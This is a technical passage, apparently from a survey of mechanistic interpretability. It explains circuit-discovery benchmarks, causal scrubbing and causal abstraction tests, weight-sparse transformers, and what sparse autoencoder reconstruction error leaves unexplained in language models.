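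*Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the algorithm the network runs is known in advance. The program might reverse a sequence, or calculate what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. Miller and colleagues found that the connections that count as part of the circuit still depend on the type of ablation. In the network that calculates proportions, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy from another input. An earlier study had tested three discovery methods based on resampling against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues tested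 them against the circuit that resampling requires, all three did.

Compiled networks are also unrealistic, since most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs. A swap inside the intended circuit had to change the output exactly as it would in the original program, and a swap anywhere else had to leave the output unchanged. Without the second requirement, the networks did part of the computation outside the intended circuit. The trained networks' weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights do. But zero ablation of components outside the circuit still affected the output, so Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely correct.

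Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 of these networks. One of the best was ACDC, which works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose replacement makes little difference. A much faster method, which estimates the effects from gradients at several points between two inputs, did about as well. A cruder version that uses a single gradient estimate did poorly. Because the networks are tiny and each does only one task, Gupta and colleagues treat them as a minimum standard. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a larger one.

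Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined a known circuit with tests on real language models in a single benchmark. For the language models, they measure how far a method's circuits are from perfect faithfulness over a range of sizes:

distance = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with *k* running from 0 to 1

Here f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the method's circuit when it contains a fraction *k* of all connections, and 0 is the best result. For the network with a known circuit, they measure the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. The table compares some results for indirect objects.

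| Method | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradients at several points between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Gradients at several points between two sets of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Similarity of activations, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.71 |

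Replacing each connection in turn gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but in a different network it recovered the known circuit less well than random scores did. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. They also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating several together, which is also why OR arrangements are hard to find. Still, the method with no interventions did poorly on faithfulness and fairly well on recovery, so a good score on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

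Gradients between two inputs gave the best average results over the benchmark's four tasks, which include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contribution was unstable.

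## Causal scrubbing: testing every part of a hypothesis at once

A faithfulness score measures whether a list of components is enough to produce a behaviour, not whether the researchers are right about what each component does. The indirect-object circuit would still score 87% if Wang and colleagues had misdescribed every head in it, because the score depends only on which heads are on the list.

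In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a test that covers the descriptions too. The test swaps activations between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, and measures how much worse the model does.

### How the swaps work

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of what the researchers think it computes, and a list that matches each step of the simpler graph to a part of the model. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. Under their hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D outputs true if either is. Under the same hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

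The hypothesis determines which activations are interchangeable between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

| Component | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number greater than 3 | true | true | yes |
| B: second number greater than 3 | true | false | no |
| C: irrelevant | any value | any value | yes |
| D: either A or B | true | true | yes |

The full test makes as many of these swaps as possible in a single run, working backwards from the output:

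1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note its correct answer, which is true.
2. D should be true for this input, so pick another input for which D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B false. For A, pick any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 1). For B, pick any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 6). For C, pick any input at all.
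4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Keep B's 2 in the same way, and take its other numbers from another random input.
5. Compute A, B and C from these numbers, pass the results to D, and compare the model's answer with the correct answer for the reference input.

The model now runs on pieces of five inputs, none of which is (5, 6, 7) or (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still true. If A also depends on the second number, the random replacement will sometimes change A's output, and the model will make mistakes it doesn't normally make. A program repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

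Chan and colleagues prefer resampling to zero or mean ablation because resampling removes only a component's information about the current input. The component's output otherwise stays normal, which later layers may need.

Researchers can also rewrite the model's graph before the test, as long as its outputs stay the same. For example, they can split a head's output into the part they can predict and a remainder, then label only the remainder as irrelevant.

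The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the model's average loss, and 0% means they raised it to the shuffled loss. The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it isn't a true percentage.

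### A network that checks parentheses

Chan and colleagues first applied the test to a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced, like (()), or unbalanced, like)(. They had already studied this network by other means, and they turned their explanation into three claims:

- Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two "counting heads" check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. A "depth head" checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
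- The counting heads use only the information at the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has written the proportion of parentheses that are opening ones.
- The depth head uses every position, and all that matters at each one is whether the depth, counted from right to left, is negative there.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, plus the source of the counting heads' information | 88% |
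| Three heads, plus the source of the depth head's information | 84% |
| All three claims | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed because each added detail allows more swaps, often several layers deep. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of them for the depth head, so small errors add up. If each of those 42 swaps had a 1% chance of introducing a sign of imbalance that the hypothesis leaves out, at least one would do so in about a third of runs, and one may be enough to make the depth head treat a balanced sequence as unbalanced.

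A lower score therefore doesn't always mean a worse explanation. A hypothesis with only one step, "the network outputs whether the sequence is balanced", recovers nearly all of the loss because it allows almost no harmful swaps, but it explains nothing about how the network works. Comparing scores is most informative when the hypotheses are about equally detailed.

The percentage can also make a result look better than it is. The network's normal loss is 0.0003 and its shuffled loss is 4.30, so a score of 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.22. A model that ignored the sequence and always gave a 26% probability of balance, the share of balanced sequences in the data, would have a lower loss, about 0.57. The researchers still consider their result meaningful, because the network is so confident that each error the swaps cause adds a lot to the loss. That is a reasonable defence, but it means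 that a score of 72% does not show that the explanation captures 72% of the mechanism.

### Induction heads

The second application was to induction heads, which make a model more likely to predict the token that followed the current token earlier in the text. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. If "Mrs Harlow" appeared earlier and the current token is "Mrs", the induction head in the second layer attends to the position recorded as following "Mrs" and copies "Harlow" from it.

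A companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes tests of this account in a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The tests used web text ending in tokens after which induction often helps. Replacing the output of the two induction heads with their output on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Each hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that it avoids. The scores for parentheses have a different zero point, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

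Under the standard account, an induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its key only on the previous token, and its value only on the token to be copied. The researchers tested these three claims one by one and then together, and revised the hypothesis four times.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
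| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads, when forming queries, as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Testing only the keys and values would have made the standard account look nearly right. Its score of 35% appeared only when all its claims were tested together. Some of the researchers who first described induction heads guessed roughly this figure when asked, so they already knew that the account left a lot out.

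The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, which recovered more loss partly because it was less specific about four of the heads. The last hypothesis includes a specific claim about three of them. These heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has the same effect as attending to the current token itself because first-layer heads receive only token embeddings. The last hypothesis is more accurate than the original but much harder to state, and the researchers acknowledge that it is neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person.

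### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because swapping inputs that share one also preserves the other. Features that usually occur together are nearly as hard to separate. In an early version of the parenthesis hypothesis, the counting heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, without checking which came first. That version recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but it was not clear from the 88% alone that something was missing.

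A hypothesis can also score better by leaving out parts of the model that lower the model's performance. If a hypothesis about the indirect-object circuit omits the heads that lower the right name's score, the test replaces their output with output from other sentences, so they suppress the right name less. This improvement can hide the damage from also omitting a part that helps.

Resampling can also remove harmful noise. If two noise terms always rise and fall together and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. If the test draws them from different inputs, the variance of the sum is only 2, so the scrubbed model may do better than it should. This happened in one experiment on the parenthesis network, when the researchers split the depth head's input at each position into several terms and drew them from different sequences. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although the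 hypothesis had become more specific, and they concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

Averaging can hide errors in causal scrubbing, as it can in faithfulness scores. Suppose a network adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high, and the last number is always 1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, the test can swap it at random. A quarter of the swaps cancel the network's error, a quarter double it, and half change nothing. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Looking at individual inputs would show that the hypothesis is false.

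A vague hypothesis passes even more easily. If its only step is "sort the list", it passes whichever sorting method the network uses. But according to a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, the test can tell quicksort from mergesort, which produce the same sorted list, if the hypothesis breaks the method into its separate steps.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy in which an adversary, either another person or a program, adds detail to the hypothesis and looks for the additions that change the score most. If the hypothesis omits a suppressing head, the adversary adds it and the score drops. In the parenthesis experiment, the adversary could require all the terms at a position to come from the same sequence, which would bring the score back to 77%. The remedy is still incomplete because the researchers had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model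 into incompatible parts.

The causal scrubbing paper also accepts that later evidence can overturn any explanation that passes the test. The test is weaker than a compact proof in this respect, but it can give informative scores where a proof would give a vacuous bound.

Causal scrubbing is awkward to use with continuous quantities, because it allows a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value at a step. It also needs suitable inputs in the dataset, and a specific combination of names at particular positions may occur only once in a huge collection of web text. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, because the program follows every path through the graph separately.

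### Two readings of the results

Two of the method's authors later drew different lessons from it in comments on *Causal scrubbing*. Buck Shlegeris thought the score was the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation accounts for, and considered the negative results the main contribution. The standard account of induction had done badly, and results for the indirect-object circuit were mediocre. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months later, which Shlegeris thought was the right decision. Shlegeris concluded that researchers won't be able to explain models beyond toy size very faithfully, and doubted that anyone ever had.

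Lawrence Chan agreed that the method often gives discouraging scores and that this partly explains why few people use it. But Chan also said it had a fair record of success on toy and very small models. Chan had used a separate implementation to test explanations of networks that do modular addition and of networks that combine permutations, and reported that the modular-addition explanation held up quite well.

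Chan's examples are toy networks and Shlegeris's pessimism is about larger ones, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The low scores are good evidence that several well-known explanations were incomplete, but weaker evidence that better explanations are impossible, because four revisions raised the score for induction from 35% to 86%. The revisions do suggest that an accurate explanation may be much longer than people would like, even for a two-layer model.

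It also isn't clear what score would be good enough. A few months after publication, one of the authors regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. The author suggested using the score to search for explanations, but judging an explanation by whether it is useful for something else, such as constructing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Shlegeris likewise recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks.

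### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can also train a model that is easier to explain. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

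Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program learned which parts of the model it could mean-ablate while keeping the loss below a target. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. When the researchers ablated only a task's circuit, performance on that task dropped severely.

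The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. A node can be as small as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. OpenAI released the models and circuits, so outsiders can test each step.

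A circuit for closing nested lists gave a more demanding test. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and uses the average to measure nesting depth. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment had the opposite effect, making the model close a simple list as if it were nested. Critics of loss recovered had asked for practical results like these, which are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size.

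Gao and colleagues nevertheless state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, which they divide into two requirements:

- If two activations of a node have the same meaning, exchanging them should not harm performance. To test a strict version of this, the researchers allowed each node only two values. Some tasks survived and others did not. A failure here is hard to interpret, because some nodes have more than two meaningful levels. One of them distinguishes being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.
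- A node outside the circuit should be replaceable with its value on any other input. The researchers replaced such nodes with averages, which is a weaker test. In early experiments, they found the full requirement much harder to meet.

Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look much better than it is, since unusual activations should hurt its performance more often than help it. They also prefer it to swapping activations within pairs of similar prompts. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so such a swap can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Causal scrubbing avoids this problem because it draws replacements from the whole dataset. They conclude that full confidence in their circuits will require some version of causal scrubbing.

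Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the best models. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

To apply the results to ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. This is evidence that the two models represent that property in related ways, but not that they share the whole circuit.

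### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing resembles a line of research, much of it from Stanford, on when a simple algorithm accurately describes a complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of this and treat causal scrubbing, ablation and several other methods as special cases. In their theory, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a neural network if matching changes to both have matching effects.

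The main test is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a source input and a base input, then copies one component's activation from the source run into the base run. The researcher makes the same change to the algorithm and compares the results:

network's output on the base, with the component set to its source value = algorithm's output on the base, with the matching variable set to its source value

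Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of input pairs for which the two sides agree.

In the example with three numbers, the correct answer for (1, 2, 7) is false. If component A takes its activation from (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis predicts that the answer will change to true. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it makes only swaps that should preserve the relevant values, and A should have different values on the two inputs. It also checks the model's average loss instead of comparing each answer with a prediction. However, an interchange intervention on A alone leaves C running on the base input, so it may miss a contribution from C that causal scrubbing would disrupt.

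The choice of test can change the verdict. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) showed that each of three such methods accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Méloux and colleagues' two algorithms for XOR also showed that a perfect score doesn't rule out other explanations. These limits matter beyond interpretability because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to explain what it means for any system to carry out a computation.

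An intermediate accuracy is as hard to interpret as an intermediate percentage of loss recovered. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, made such scores more useful by finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. They connect two inputs if swapping activations between them, in both directions, has the predicted effect. They look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and examine how its inputs differ from the rest.

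They demonstrated this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half of the time. They started with the deliberately crude hypothesis that a certain place in the network holds the final answer, which had an interchange accuracy of about 78%. In nearly all of the inputs in the well-explained group, P and Q were not both true, so the final answer was R. In most of the other inputs, both were true. This suggested that the place holds only the value of R.

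A calculation supports their diagnosis. If the place holds only R, a swap contradicts the crude hypothesis when R is false in the source and "P and Q" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. If the values are independent, this happens with probability ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 19%, so the expected accuracy is about 81%. Li and colleagues measured 78%, which is close.

They then added "P and Q" to the hypothesis as a separate step and repeated the procedure, which identified P as the next missing piece and led them to the complete formula. They also trained classifiers that could predict which group a new input belonged to, so the division wasn't specific to the original sample. They applied the method to factual recall and to tracking which items in a text belong together, but they recovered a whole hypothesis from scratch only in the logic task, where they knew the right formula in advance.

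## Reconstruction error and what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions need a hypothesis about what each part of a model represents. Such a hypothesis is hard to state in terms of neurons, so researchers often use the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, hoping that each entry corresponds to one feature.

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation never quite matches the original, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. Anyone with the model and the SAE can measure this error with little compute, but it is much harder to find out what it contains and how much the model relies on it.

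### From activation to code and back

An SAE works on one activation vector *x* at a time, for example the residual stream at one position after layer 20. Its encoder turns the vector into a code *z*, which has one number for every dictionary entry, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results together to get the reconstruction *x̂*:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

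x̂ = Dz + b

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The columns of D are the directions in the dictionary, and σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU.

For example, an activation might be (3.3, 3.9) and a dictionary might have three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that measures how far the activation extends along each direction gives 3.3, 3.9 and 5.1. If the code may contain only one nonzero number, it keeps the 5.1. The reconstruction is then 5.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.06, 4.08), and the error is (0.24, −0.18), whose length is about 6% of the activation's.

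The original training loss has two terms:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the code)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second pushes the numbers in the code towards zero, with a strength λ that the researchers choose. Without the second term, a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly using almost any set of directions.

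The penalty also lowers the correct numbers along with the unnecessary ones, so the reconstructions come out too small. Two newer types of SAE largely avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest numbers in the code and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry and sets the entry to zero unless it exceeds that threshold.

### Measuring the error

An SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in its code. Its reconstruction error means little unless L0 is also reported, because using more entries makes reconstruction easier.

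The fraction of variance unexplained compares the SAE with the simplest possible guess, which is always to give the average activation:

fraction unexplained = average of |x − x̂|² / average of |x − average activation|²

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations perfectly and 1 when it does no better than always guessing the mean activation. An SAE with a value of 0.25 explains 75% of the variance.

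The third measure, loss recovered, tests the effect on the model. Researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and see how well it predicts text:

loss recovered = (loss with the activation removed − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the activation removed − normal loss)

For sparse autoencoders, 0% loss recovered usually corresponds to the model's loss when the whole activation is set to zero. Causal scrubbing also reports loss recovered, but sets 0% at the loss with shuffled answers.

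This score can make a poor SAE look excellent. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation removed and 2.3 with the SAE inserted. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 97%. But a rise of 0.3 can be large. In the Pythia family of open language models, 0.3 is roughly the gap in loss between the models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters.

The score is generous because zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the model has computed up to that layer, so almost any reconstruction does better. Some researchers use mean ablation as the zero point instead. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the two kinds of score are not comparable.

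In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, about five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

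Both figures describe the same rise in loss. The second sounds much worse because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the last 90% of the compute lowers the average loss only slightly. That improvement may still include much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one, which is a good reason to prefer the compute figure. The compute figure measures the damage from a single SAE at a single layer, while explaining a whole model would require SAEs at many layers.

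Average loss is also limited because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If the SAE changes only the probabilities of other tokens, the loss stays the same. Researchers therefore also measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with and without the SAE.

### Error that a wider dictionary does not remove

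The obvious way to reduce the error is to add entries to the dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. With 32 active entries and a dictionary of *n* entries, their fitted constants give approximately:

fraction unexplained ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term shrinks by about 11% each time the dictionary doubles in size, while the second doesn't depend on dictionary size.

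| Entries in the dictionary | Part that shrinks with size | Constant part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If the formula holds beyond the sizes that Gao and colleagues tested, even an infinitely wide dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. Allowing more active entries reduces this share only slowly, to about 18 percent with 128 active entries.

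Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether the error should have a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggested that part of each activation may have no sparse structure, like random noise. A control experiment reported in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* supports this idea. The error on GPT-2 small's activations fell as dictionary width to the power −0.26, but on pure noise with the same number of dimensions the power was only −0.04. Widening an SAE hardly reduces its error on noise, so a noisy component would look like a constant floor.

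SAEs for other models show a similar floor. For one middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives this fit:

fraction unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

Under this formula, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 entries to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no further increase would bring it below 18.6%.

The floor is extrapolated beyond the data and applies to SAEs trained in a particular way, so it doesn't prove that the remaining variance is impossible to explain. It also doesn't show what the extra entries in a wide dictionary represent. Some features are curved, such as a circle of points for the days of the week. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an SAE trained on points around a circle can lower its loss slightly by "tiling" the circle with many entries, each covering a short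 stretch. Error can therefore fall because extra entries divide a feature the dictionary already contained into shorter stretches.

### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors seemed to harm a model far more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model needed.

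Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and got the same result, but they argued that the random errors were the wrong standard. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A step in a completely random direction goes mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model's output is less sensitive to those.

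An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison moved each activation towards another, randomly generated one. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this overcorrected, because moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original, which does a lot of damage in itself. They instead generated two artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, and moved each activation in the direction of the difference between the two. Using the difference between two real activations gave nearly the same result.

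With these new directions, random errors usually did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same size. The damage was almost identical at layer 6 but differed considerably at some other layers. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that SAE errors are not abnormally harmful on average, but did not explain the differences between layers.

Their reply makes SAE errors look more ordinary, but the errors are just as damaging. It also shows that the errors tend to lie in directions along which real activations vary, as we would expect if they consist partly of features missing from the dictionary.

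The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to minimise the change in the model's output instead of the distance between activation and reconstruction. These SAEs generally had larger reconstruction errors but changed the predictions less. The survey gives an extreme example from GPT-2 small, where the direction with the most variance at one point in the network has no effect on the output except at the start of a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 entries for that direction, while an SAE trained on the output used two.

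Conversely, a small part of an activation can have a large effect. In a 2026 experiment described in the survey, Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The first was a sum of 16 directions chosen for their influence on the model's output, and it typically contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else had this effect in only 5%. The models are not public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. But if the result is typical, an SAE could explain 90% of the variance and still miss the part that most affects the output.

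### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter". They found that SAE errors are surprisingly predictable, which random errors would not be.

They studied published SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran text through the models to collect about 247,000 activations, then fitted two linear formulas to 150,000 of these. A linear formula can only multiply the numbers in an activation by fixed weights and add up the results. The researchers then tested both formulas on the remaining activations.

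The first formula predicts the size of the error. Except in the first and last few layers, it explained about 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, which Engels and colleagues summarize as over 90%. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse in most layers.

The second formula predicts the error vector, including its direction. It explained about half of the variance, with a range of 15% to 72%, and explained less for wider SAEs and for those with more active entries. According to the survey, this figure is an average of separate scores for each coordinate. Coordinates with small errors count as much as those with large errors, so the figure is not the fraction of the total error that the formula explains.

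Missing features would explain both results. If the activations contain a direction for legal language that the dictionary lacks, the SAE leaves out the part of each activation along that direction, and a fixed matrix can calculate that part from the activation. The error's size is predictable for a similar reason. If two missing features lie at right angles and have strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are active, the squared length of the error is 9 when only the first is active, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are. A linear formula can predict this exactly by adding 9 for the first feature and 16 for the second.

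Short reconstructions do not fully explain how well a linear formula predicts the error. If the reconstructions were only too short, the error would point in the same direction as the activation, which would make it easy to predict. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. Pure shrinkage would have given a value close to 1.

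They also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. A small SAE's error, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger SAE's error well, so the two mostly have high error on the same tokens. Researchers can therefore estimate where a larger SAE will do badly without training it. The result also suggests that adding more entries may not resolve the difficult cases.

### The linear and nonlinear parts

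Engels and colleagues used their second formula to split each error in two:

error = linear part (predicted from the activation) + nonlinear part (the rest)

In one middle layer of each Gemma model, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew and the number of active entries stayed about the same. The nonlinear part remained roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat, although too few SAEs were published to be sure. If the trends in the middle layers continue, an extremely wide SAE would still have about as much nonlinear error, and some linear error.

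They then ran three experiments to find out whether the two parts really differ in kind:

- They predicted the size of each part from the activation. This worked notably less well for the nonlinear part, which suggests that it isn't a sum of a few missing features.
- They trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's errors, choosing a case where the two parts were about equally large. The new SAE left 54% of the linear part's variance unexplained and 59% of the nonlinear part's. A language model also found the entries for the linear part about five percentage points easier to interpret.
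- They added one part back to the reconstruction and measured the model's loss. Each part restored the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

The first two results suggest that the two parts of the error differ, but the second result is modest. A difference of five percentage points in a single comparison doesn't show that only one part contains features. The third result matters most in practice because it rules out the possibility that the nonlinear part is noise that doesn't affect the model.

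To explain the pattern, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources:

error = features missing from the dictionary + a dense component that no short list of features can represent + mistakes introduced by the SAE

They suggested that the first two sources account for most of the linear part, and that the SAE's own mistakes account for most of the nonlinear part. To test this, they needed activations whose features were known, so they treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations. They hid some dictionary entries to imitate missing features, and added random noise to imitate the other two sources.

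The method worked well in this setting. The estimate of the dense component rose with the amount of noise added to the artificial activations (a correlation of 0.98), and the estimate of the nonlinear part rose with the amount added to the SAE's output (0.90). But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions instead of dictionary entries, so it depends on real activations having the same kind of structure as SAE reconstructions.

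There is some reason to doubt that sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents capture all the structure in a model's activations. When researchers gradually change a real activation, the model's output barely changes at first, and this flat region is called a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack these plateaus, even when they match the statistics and geometry of real ones.

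Engels and colleagues also tested whether the encoder was causing the SAE's errors. An encoder computes the code in a single step, which may not produce the best one. They replaced it with a slower search for the best code for each activation, using the same dictionary and the same number of active entries. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of that part. The directions in the dictionary could be slightly wrong, or some of the dense component could be in the nonlinear part after all.

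Information from elsewhere in the network was slightly more useful for predicting the error. The residual stream before a layer and the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP each have their own SAE. A linear function of the output of one of these SAEs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part of the error and 6% to 10% of the whole error.

The "linear" part of the error is only the part that a linear formula can predict from the activation. It may include dense structure that nobody could interpret, and the nonlinear part may include features that the formula missed. The experiments establish that the error has structure, that part of it persists in the wider dictionaries tested, and that the model is sensitive to all of it, but they don't identify what the persistent part is.

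### Newer SAEs

Several later projects reduced the total error, but there is less evidence that they reduced the part that remains when dictionaries are made wider. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) restricted the kind of training text instead of changing the architecture. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of the two Gemma models, and compared them with published general-purpose SAEs.

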